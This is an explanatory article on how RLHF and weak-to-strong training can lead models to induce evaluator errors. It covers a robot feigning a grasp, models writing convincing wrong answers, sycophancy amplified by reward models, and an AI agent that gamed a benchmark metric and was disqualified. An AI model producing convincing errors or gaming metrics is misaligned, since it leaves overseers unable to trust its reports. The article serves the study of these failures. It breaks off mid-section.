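# How a model's own outputs cause people to misjudge it

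## Two ways to supervise a stronger model

Developers shape a language model's behavior largely by telling it which answers are good. That information comes from people, or from other models that stand in for people, and some of it is wrong. Evaluators overlook errors and sometimes mistake a confident tone for knowledge. The problem grows as models take on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Two common ways to supply the information are to judge what the model produces and to label a set of questions beforehand for the model to learn from. Mistakes enter training differently in each case, and a small experiment from 2017 shows why the difference matters.

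Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human judgments instead of a written goal. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the desired behavior. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The raters could not tell the difference on a flat screen, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The robot learned the false grasp without any intent to fool people, because training strengthened whatever the raters preferred and the false grasp looked as good to them as a real one. It was presumably also easier for the learning algorithm to find.

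### Judging the answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published the same year by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described the method behind these experiments. Reinforcement learning papers call the model being trained the policy; a more general word is the student. The evaluator is the person or model that approves or rejects the student's output.

Three processes run at the same time. The student acts, producing video. An evaluator watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the evaluator's choices, and the student trains to get high scores from that network. The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch. In these experiments, people gave feedback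 on less than 1% of the student's interactions. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours.

To get from choices to scores, the method assumes a simple relation between the two, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model scores clip A higher than clip B by an amount d, then the evaluator should prefer A with probability

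1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 times the expression above plus 0.05, which never exceeds 95% however large the lead. This is a reasonable model of a rater whose attention wanders, since the chance of a slip is the same for every pair of clips. It fits the robot hand badly, because anyone who watched that clip from that angle was likely to make the same mistake.

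The method moved from robots to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them, with the same Bradley-Terry relation. Finally the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization method makes high-scoring answers more likely. Four methods for using the preferences come up repeatedly in this literature:

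- PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares each answer's score with the score that a learned value function predicted, makes better-than-predicted answers more likely, and limits how far any one update can push the student.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value function. It draws several answers to one question and favors those that score above the group's average.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model. It works through stored pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
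- Best-of-N selection draws N answers, returns the one with the highest score, and leaves the student itself unchanged.

PPO, GRPO and best-of-N all score answers that the current student has just produced. Basic DPO uses comparisons collected before training, usually between answers that earlier or other models wrote. That puts it somewhat closer to labeling in advance, although newer variants collect preferences on the student's new answers during training.

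RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. When a program can check the answer to a task, as with many math problems, developers can use the result of that check as the reward instead of human preference. For the many tasks that have no such check, they still rely on the judgment of people or of models that imitate people's judgment.

### Labeling the questions in advance

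RLHF works well when evaluators can tell a good answer from a bad one. The second way to supervise a stronger model starts from the case where they can't, for example because the model has written a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to run experiments before models in general had outgrown their supervisors, so they had a small language model stand in for the human overseer and a much larger one stand in for the model that knows more than its overseer.

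Their protocol has three steps. First, they train the small model on gold labels (trusted correct answers) and have it label a new set of questions. Some of its labels are wrong, and they leave those in. Second, they train the large model on the small model's labels. The small model is a fixed weak labeler, meaning that it labels each question once, without access to the large model's outputs. Third, they train another copy of the large model on gold labels to measure how well it could have done under ideal supervision.

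These steps yield three accuracies, and one number combines them. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on gold labels − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student trained on its labels answers 72% correctly, and the same large model trained on gold labels answers 80% correctly. The student has made up 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 means weak labels worked as well as gold ones, and a negative value means the student did worse than its supervisor. Because the PGR divides by the gap, it is unreliable when the gap is small. If the gap is only two points, one point of measurement noise in the student's accuracy shifts the PGR by 0.5.

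When Burns and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. They call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. One might have expected a PGR near zero, because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. They argue that the large model already learned most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it should perform. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the large model recovered only about 10% of the gap.

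A reward model performs that last task in RLHF, so this is where the two ways of supervising are most alike. But Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy. They did not train a student against it, and they left for later work the question of its robustness under optimization pressure, meaning how accurate its ratings remain when a student is trained to score highly on them.

The appeal of small models as stand-ins for human overseers is mostly practical. Researchers can pick any pair of models and repeat an experiment as often as they like without recruiting human subjects. They can also pick any task with known answers and use those answers to score the result. If the overseers were humans at the limit of their understanding, it would be hard to find anyone who could say whether the student or the overseer was right.

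In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, partly because each training run then took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which presents the same study, the agents' best method also transferred to math (0.94) and less fully to coding (0.47). The method brought no statistically significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

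The project also revealed a weakness in the PGR score. On the math task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entry. A high PGR shows that the strong model did well on the test, but a researcher has to check separately whether the weak supervision was the reason.

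### Random and systematic errors

A student can do better than the labels it learned from. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and it depends on what kind of errors the labels contain.

Suppose a student learns to sort product reviews into positive and negative from a labeler that flips each correct label with a probability of 30%, regardless of what the review says. Among reviews that complain about a broken kettle, about 70% will then be labeled "negative" and 30% "positive". If the student goes with the majority of the labels it has seen on such reviews, it is wrong 30% of the time with one labeled review, 22% with three, 8% with eleven, and about 0.001% with 101. In general, if η is the probability of a flip, the correct label's expected share of the labels exceeds the wrong label's by (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η, which is positive whenever η is below one half. Chance fluctuations around this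 lead shrink as the data grow, so with enough labels the majority will be correct. The number required rises roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, calculate how much a noisy label is worth relative to a gold one. For a balanced yes-or-no task where labels are flipped at random with error rate η, a noisy label is worth 1 − H(η) of a gold one, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) measures how much uncertainty the flips add. At a 30% error rate, a noisy label is worth about an eighth of a gold one, and at 45% it is worth less than a hundredth. Each such label adds little, but under these assumptions adding more of them never hurts.

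Suppose a second labeler also gets 30% of the reviews wrong, but its errors follow a pattern. It reads every plain review correctly and mistakes every sarcastic complaint ("Great, another broken kettle") for praise, and 30% of the reviews are sarcastic complaints. Since all of these complaints get the same wrong label, more reviews add more evidence for the rule that sarcasm counts as praise. A student that can recognize sarcasm can learn that rule, even though this labeler is as accurate as the first, whose errors average out.

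For a frozen labeler of this second kind, Xu and colleagues split the student's error into a part that shrinks with more labels of any sort and a part that only gold labels can reduce. To test the consequences, they used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and text, to label medical images, then trained smaller networks on those labels. They also trained the same networks on labels with the same share of errors placed at random. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In two of the three datasets, BiomedCLIP's systematic errors lowered AUC more than random errors did, by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 on pictures of skin lesions.

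On chest X-rays the result went the other way, with the systematic errors ahead by 0.03 to 0.04. BiomedCLIP did little more there than separate normal from abnormal images, but that distinction still carried information about many diseases, and random flips destroyed that information. Whether systematic errors are worse than random ones therefore depends on what a model can learn from their pattern.

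The tissue-slide results also show how hard the limit can be to exceed. Six student networks, the largest with eleven times the parameters of the smallest, all scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when weak labels dominated their training. Once the researchers had around 100 expert labels, adding weak ones made the students worse.

This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' experiments, in which students did outperform their supervisors. The difference probably lies in the students' starting capabilities. The networks in the medical study were smaller than the model that labeled their data, while Burns and colleagues used students with far more pretraining than their supervisor, which gave them knowledge that could counteract a wrong label. According to recent theory, as summarized in *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data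 lets them correct these. Roughly, the questions that the teacher gets wrong have to lie close, in the student's own representation, to questions that the teacher gets right. Burns and colleagues also note that with infinite data, even these students should end up imitating their supervisor perfectly if they are simply trained to fit the weak labels, giving a PGR of zero.

A fixed weak labeler makes all its errors, random or systematic, before the student's training starts. If it misreads sarcasm, it mislabels the same reviews no matter how good the student is or how far training has progressed. A researcher with gold labels therefore needs to count the errors only once.

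Nobody could have made such a count for the robot hand, because the raters misjudged a pose that did not exist until training produced it. The more reliably the student struck that pose, the more chances the raters had to be wrong. The reward model assumed a constant 10% chance of a random answer, which could not account for this. Something similar can happen with text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers while barely changing how many were correct. Experiments with fixed labels have taught researchers a good deal about learning from a supervisor who is often wrong, but they don't show what happens when the supervisor's errors respond to the student.

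## Errors that depend on the answer being judged

When an evaluator judges answers, whether it makes a mistake depends on what the student wrote as well as on the question, whereas a fixed weak labeler's mistakes depend only on the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards that are sometimes wrong, lists a math checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. This flaw causes no errors until a student gives such an answer, for example 12,346 where 12,345 is correct. If a student starts making that slip on every such question, the checker will be wrong on all of them, even though its code has not changed.

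### The chance of error on a given answer

Let e(x, y) be the probability that the evaluator misjudges answer y to question x, either by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. For the math checker, this probability is 1 when the correct answer is large enough and y is off by one. For people, it is usually between 0 and 1, because the same person may notice a mistake one day and miss it the next.

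If π(y | x) is the probability that the student gives answer y to question x, the evaluator's error rate is

E = average over questions x of Σ_y π(y | x) · e(x, y).

Training the student changes π, which can change E even if e stays the same. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The evaluator rejects the correct one 10% of the time, approves a wrong one with an obvious error 20% of the time, and approves a wrong one with a hidden error 70% of the time. If the student gives these answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 25%. If training shifts the probabilities to 50%, 5% and 45%, the error rate rises to 37.5%, even though the evaluator is no more likely to misjudge any given answer.

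Some analyses of noisy rewards leave this possibility out. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a simulated checker approves every correct program with one fixed probability and every wrong program with another, so e takes only two values. All wrong programs then earn the same reward on average, and training has no basis for favoring one over another. Learning in this model depends on J, the approval probability for correct programs minus that for wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, in both theory and coding experiments, learning slows as J shrinks, stalls when J is zero and reverses when J is negative.

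Evaluators can change as well. Raters who have seen a long run of good answers may check less carefully, tired raters may miss more, and raters who have learned to recognize a trick may miss less. All of these alter e itself. If a project starts with student π₀ and evaluator e₀ and ends with π₁ and e₁, the change in the error rate has two parts:

E(π₁, e₁) − E(π₀, e₀) = [E(π₁, e₀) − E(π₀, e₀)] + [E(π₁, e₁) − E(π₁, e₀)].

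The first bracket is the effect of the new answers on the original evaluator, and the second is the effect of the change in the evaluator. When the evaluator is a model, researchers can isolate the effect of the answers by having an unchanged copy of it judge both the old and new ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter language model that trained on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. A frozen copy of the original judge approved 65% of the wrong answers the model wrote before training and 89% of those it wrote afterwards, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. A human evaluator can't be copied this way, but experimenters can hide which version of the student wrote each answer, as Wen and colleagues did, so that trust and fatigue affect both versions about equally.

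### Approval and accuracy

A developer without gold labels sees only how often the evaluator approves. To relate that figure to accuracy, Zhou separates two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Every approved answer is either correct or a false positive, so

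approval = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

In the example above, the student starts with an accuracy of 50%. Out of every 100 answers, 50 are wrong, and the evaluator approves 20 of those, 6 with obvious errors and 14 with hidden ones. The false positive rate is therefore 40%. The false negative rate is 10%, so the evaluator also approves 45 of the 50 correct answers, which brings total approval to 65%. After the shift towards hidden errors, the false positive rate is 65% and approval reaches 77.5%. The developer sees a gain of 12.5 points, although the student's accuracy has not improved.

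Approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, because the false positive rate cannot exceed 100%. An evaluator who approves everything overstates accuracy by 5 points when the student is right 95% of the time, and by 80 points when it is right 20% of the time.

An evaluator can be unreliable even when the gap is zero. Suppose the model is 80% accurate and the evaluator has the original error rates of 40% and 10%. Out of every 100 answers, the evaluator approves 8 wrong ones and rejects 8 correct ones. The approval rate then equals the model's accuracy, even though the evaluator has misjudged 16 answers.

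### Why misjudgments increase

Misjudgments can become more frequent because the student gives more wrong answers, because it has stopped making obvious errors but still makes hidden ones, or because its wrong answers have become more convincing. In the table, the evaluator is the same as in the example and only the answers change.

| Per 100 answers | Starting student | Same student, harder questions | Honest improvement | More convincing errors |
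|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong, obvious error | 30 | 42 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, hidden error | 20 | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 28 | 12 | 32.5 |
| Correct but rejected | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| All misjudgments | 25 | 31 | 20 | 37.5 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Approval | 65% | 55% | 84% | 77.5% |

On harder questions, the model gives more wrong answers, and misjudgments rise from 25 to 31 only because this evaluator errs more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. The false positive rate stays at 40%, so a researcher who tracks it can recognize this case.

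The student that reaches 80% accuracy has mostly fixed the errors that were easy to see. Misjudgments fall from 25 to 20, and approval overstates accuracy by 4 points, down from 15. But because the remaining errors are harder to see, the false positive rate rises to 60%, almost as high as for the student with more convincing errors. Someone who looked at that rate alone might wrongly conclude that training had made the student misleading.

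Comparing the same questions before and after training separates the two cases. The improved student still gets 20 questions wrong. If its answers to those questions have not changed, the evaluator's false positive rate on them was already 60% before training. The student with more convincing errors gets the same 50 questions wrong before and after, and the false positive rate on them rises from 40% to 65%.

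This comparison isn't always enough, because a more capable model may also make subtler mistakes on the questions it still gets wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models solve problems in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge all the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, even on problems for which every model had produced a wrong solution. For one judge, Gupta and Joshi found that this effect reduced the share of wrong answers caught from 68% to 17%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges on open-ended math problems, and all three spotted errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

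None of this required training against that judge. Greater capability probably explains much of the pattern, although developers often tune such models on human preferences, which may have contributed.

To separate the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of capability, researchers can train a second copy of the student on the same questions with the same algorithm, but reward it for matching the gold labels. If the false positive rate rises equally in both copies, rewarding approval is not the reason. In Zhou's experiment, the copy rewarded for correct answers gained about 3 points of accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed. The copy trained on the judge's verdicts gained 14 points of approval and no accuracy. Wen and colleagues ran a similar control with human evaluators. Rewarding only the final answer does little to improve the explanation around it,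 so part of the difference between the copies could come from the approval-trained copy writing better in general.

An induced error is a mistake in judging that became more likely because of what the student learned to output. The student whose wrong answers became more convincing induces 12.5 additional mistakes per 100 answers. The student that gives more correct answers, and leaves its remaining wrong answers unchanged, induces no false positives.

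### Which questions a student can exploit

If a student earns its reward by matching a fixed weak labeler's labels, a wrong answer can earn reward only when the labeler gave the same wrong answer. If the labeler mislabels 30 questions out of 100, wrong answers can earn reward only on those 30.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) examines this case in speech recognition, where one model's transcripts are used to reward another model, the student. When a transcript contains a wrong word and none of the student's sampled attempts contains it, they all lose the same amount of reward. GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average, so the loss cancels. The mistake therefore influences training only in proportion to the probability that the student makes the same mistake, which is usually low because different models tend to make different mistakes. In ordinary imitation training,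 the wrong word is the target, so every pass over the data pushes the student towards it.

Fixed errors can still be predictable. *Trust Functions* trains a small network on a weak teacher's internal activations to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. A student can also learn patterns in the errors, as with the sarcastic complaints, but this does not add mislabeled questions to the data.

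An evaluator that judges answers can reward the student for a wrong answer on any question where the student finds one that the evaluator approves. Such questions can be common even if the evaluator's false positive rate is low. Suppose an evaluator approves only 5% of wrong answers, and the student tries 50 different wrong answers to each question during training. If the approvals were independent, the evaluator would approve at least one wrong answer on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of the questions. That is about three times the 30% that the labeler gets wrong.

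Independence is an extreme assumption, because an evaluator who knows the answer to a question will probably reject every wrong answer to it. If all the wrong approvals fell on questions where the evaluator approves anything, only 5% of the questions would be open to exploitation. Real evaluators presumably fall between these two extremes, depending on how many ways an answer can be wrong and how widely the student explores them. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the student can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

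If the student returns only "yes" or "no", the evaluator has to decide which is right from the question alone, so judging the answer amounts to labeling the question. Explanations, proofs and programs give the evaluator more information, some of which may be misleading.

Labels can also depend on a model's behavior even when every final answer is checked correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic method for labeling single steps of a solution. A model continues from the step eight times, and the step is labeled correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer. But a capable model may correct an earlier mistake as it continues. If each continuation has a 5% chance of doing so, a wrong step is labeled correct 34% of the time. If the chance is 25%, this happens 90% of the time. Xie and colleagues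 call this policy-dependent label noise. The error comes from treating a model's eventual success as evidence about one step.

### Sycophancy, deception and flawed reward models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. It can lead evaluators to approve a wrong answer because the answer matches what they already believe. But flattery does not mislead users who recognize it and enjoy it anyway. Errors can also arise without flattery, as with the robot hand, whose pose had nothing to do with the raters' opinions.

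A model can induce errors without intending to create a false belief, as the robot's false grasp shows, so induced errors don't require deception in the usual sense. They also don't require deceptive alignment, a hypothesized failure in which a model behaves well during training to protect its other goals from modification.

Wen and colleagues call this behavior "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading through its instructions, its training data or a reward designed to be exploited. The term leaves open what the model represents about its answers. The distinction between intended and unintended sophistry seems to matter for detection. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers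 had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden cue, but it was little better than chance at recognizing incorrect programs written by a model trained with RLHF.

Flaws in a reward model are a separate problem. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that was trained on an automatic word-overlap score and learned to write barely readable summaries. Anyone who read a few of them could see that something had gone wrong.

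*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains one way such flaws arise. Developers fit the reward model to people's judgments of an early student's answers. If the reward model is too simple to capture those judgments perfectly, the version that fits best on early answers is generally not the best fit for later ones. Even unlimited comparisons of early answers would not solve this.

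New human judgments can correct a reward model where people judge answers better than it does, but they are much less useful where people also approve the wrong answers. One way to check whether people do is to show evaluators the answers that the reward model scores highly and compare their verdicts with gold labels. Wen and colleagues point out that it is harder for a model to learn to mislead people than to mislead the reward model, because it trains on the reward model's scores and not directly on people's reactions. But the reward model may well have picked up some of people's weaknesses.

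### Performative prediction

Evaluators, like some other forecasters, make predictions that affect what they are trying to predict. For example, a traffic app that reports a clear road can send drivers there and make its own report false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was forecasting. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction.

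Standard theory measures a model's average loss on a fixed distribution of data, D. Performative prediction replaces D with D(θ), the data that result once the world has responded to a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimize, called the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

The parameters now appear twice, since they determine both the predictions and the data. When an evaluator supervises a student, θ describes the evaluator, which predicts whether answers are correct, and D(θ) contains the answers the student gives after training against that evaluator. With a fixed weak labeler, D is constant, as in the ordinary case, because the questions stay the same whatever labels it assigns.

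Lending offers a close parallel. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes loan applicants who improve their finances from those who change only the features that a bank's model measures. A given profile implies the same chance of repayment as before if applicants have improved their finances, but a good profile may imply a lower chance than before if they have changed only the measured features.

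The same happens with answers that look careful. Suppose that in the earlier table, these are the correct answers and the wrong answers with hidden errors. For the starting student, 50 of the 70 careful-looking answers are correct, or 71%. The figure is 83% after honest improvement and 53% after the shift to more convincing errors. An evaluator who trusts careful-looking answers can therefore become less reliable without changing how they judge.

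The obvious response is to collect judgments on the new answers, retrain the evaluator and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes a little, β how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance.

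Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply this result to repeated rounds of RLHF, treating the reward model as the predictor. They conclude that the condition generally fails. A small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different student, so ε has no useful bound and the theorem does not guarantee convergence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a practical version of the same loop, in which the reward model shapes the student and the student's answers become the reward model's next training data. Errors can accumulate, and they are hard to correct with feedback once the student no longer produces varied answers.

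A model can be stable without being good, because stability means only that retraining the model on the data that results from its use would return the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A stable evaluator could still approve many wrong answers if no available alternative would do better on the answers it now receives.

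The theory overlaps with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the two as the same. Predictions can also make themselves come true, as when a video site recommends a clip and thereby gets people to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accordingly distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means predicting better on the data as they are, and steering means moving the data towards cases that are easier to predict. An evaluator could in principle steer by rewarding answers laid out so that any mistake is easy to see, which would lower its error rate even if it became no better at finding hidden mistakes.

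## Why training can favor convincing wrong answers

When an evaluator's mistakes depend on the answer, a student can learn to induce them, but it could also learn to answer correctly. The argument that training will often make wrong answers more convincing has three premises: evaluators approve some wrong answers more than others, training shifts probability towards the answers they approve, and students can find convincing wrong answers more easily than correct ones. The first two premises are enough to make the remaining errors more convincing. Accuracy also suffers only if convincing wrong answers are easier to find than correct ones or receive more reward.

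### Some wrong answers earn more than others

If an evaluator approved every wrong answer at the same rate, the model being trained would gain nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this cancels a uniform false positive rate. A uniform rate weakens the training signal without favoring any particular mistake.

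*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured how reward models score one kind of convincing error, agreement with a user's mistake. The study took factual questions from public benchmarks and added either a hesitant guess from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

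The reward models favored correction on the other 60% to 70% of prompts, so the incentive was usually right. Tone may also explain part of the gap. The researchers got the two sets of answers by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they did not control for length or warmth.

The reward model learns such a preference from the people whose choices it imitates. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one with probability P, the Bradley-Terry model gives the agreeing answer a score lead of log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of that choice. Shapira and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters' choices exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average of these log-odds. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, its lead is log(0.6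 / 0.4), or about 0.41. When the reward model can only approximate the raters' choices, a small bias among raters may disappear or even reverse in the model's scores.

The average reward can favor correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is very bad and wins only 1%. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of the pairs, but the average log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction.

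Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

People's errors, like a fixed labeler's, average out as noise only if they follow no pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could keep pushing raters' judgments in the same direction, even when the raters work independently. Their paper offers this as a hypothesis about working conditions, without evidence that those conditions harmed any deployed model. Convincing wrong answers raise the same concern, because an error that is hard for one rater to see is hard for the others too.

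Automatic checkers have shared weak spots too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined test suites that let some wrong programs pass. Each task's leakiness correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between model families, so the same tasks tended to let through wrong programs from different families.

### How training shifts probability

Most RLHF training balances two aims. The student should earn a high reward, and it should stay close to the model it started from. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the trained student's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Shapira and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

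average reward − KL divergence / β,

where β is the optimization pressure. A larger β makes distance cheaper. If π₀ is the starting student and r the reward, the best possible student under this objective is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called the tilted distribution. It multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.5 at β = 2 and by 7.4 at β = 10. PPO only approximates this solution, and only if the network is flexible enough and trains for long enough.

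How common will some feature of the answers become? Let g be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem gives the exact change:

share with the feature after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the answers that the starting student already gives, and it is positive if answers with the feature tend to have high values of exp(βr). The feature does not have to cause the high reward. A confident tone will spread if it happens to accompany highly rated answers, even if the evaluator ignores tone.

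For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem reduces to comparing two groups. If p is the share of answers with the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) with and without it, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the student almost always or almost never shows the feature, so training then changes how often it appears only slightly.

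At very low pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the comparison depends on the average reward in each group. At higher pressure, the top-scoring answers dominate. In the example where one in ten agreeing answers was terrible, correction had the higher average reward. But agreement starts to gain on correction once β passes about 0.1, because the model soon stops producing the terrible answers and the remaining agreeing answers score higher than corrections.

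Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting student's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The average of g changes by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)). Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a wrong answer that scores 0.01 above every correct one is chosen as reliably as one that scores 10 points above.

To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues split their prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N with the same reward model to a different language model. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less common on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training. Since the theorem is a mathematical identity, the best-of-N result mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries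 over to another's. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase. The mechanism is one possible explanation for the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a student answers correctly with probability 0.5, gives a plainly wrong answer with probability 0.4 and gives a convincing wrong answer with probability 0.1. The rewards are 1, 0 and 1.2. The convincing answer might earn more than the correct one because it is simpler or closer to what the evaluator expected. The tilted distribution then gives these results:

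| Optimization pressure β | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% | 65% | 40% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 8% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| Convincing but wrong | 10% | 21% | 35% | 60% |
| Share of wrong answers that are convincing | 20% | 73% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

Light training improves accuracy because many answers are plainly wrong at first, and most of the probability they lose goes to correct ones. Accuracy peaks at about 72% near β = 2.5. After that, few plainly wrong answers are left, and training moves probability from correct answers to convincing wrong ones. At β = 8, the student is about as accurate as it was before training. The average reward rises the whole time, so a developer who looks only at the reward would have no reason to stop.

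The turning point follows from another of Shapira and colleagues' results. As β increases, the share of correct answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and reward across the current student's answers. Accuracy therefore rises as long as correct answers get a higher average reward than the student's current wrong answers. At the start, the wrong answers' average reward is 0.24. Once five out of six of them are convincing, their average reward reaches 1, the same as for correct answers, and accuracy stops rising.

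With best-of-N, accuracy in this example is 0.9^N − 0.4^N. It peaks at 67% for N = 3 and falls to 19% for N = 16. These figures would be the same if the convincing answer scored 1.01 instead of 1.2.

### When correct answers earn more

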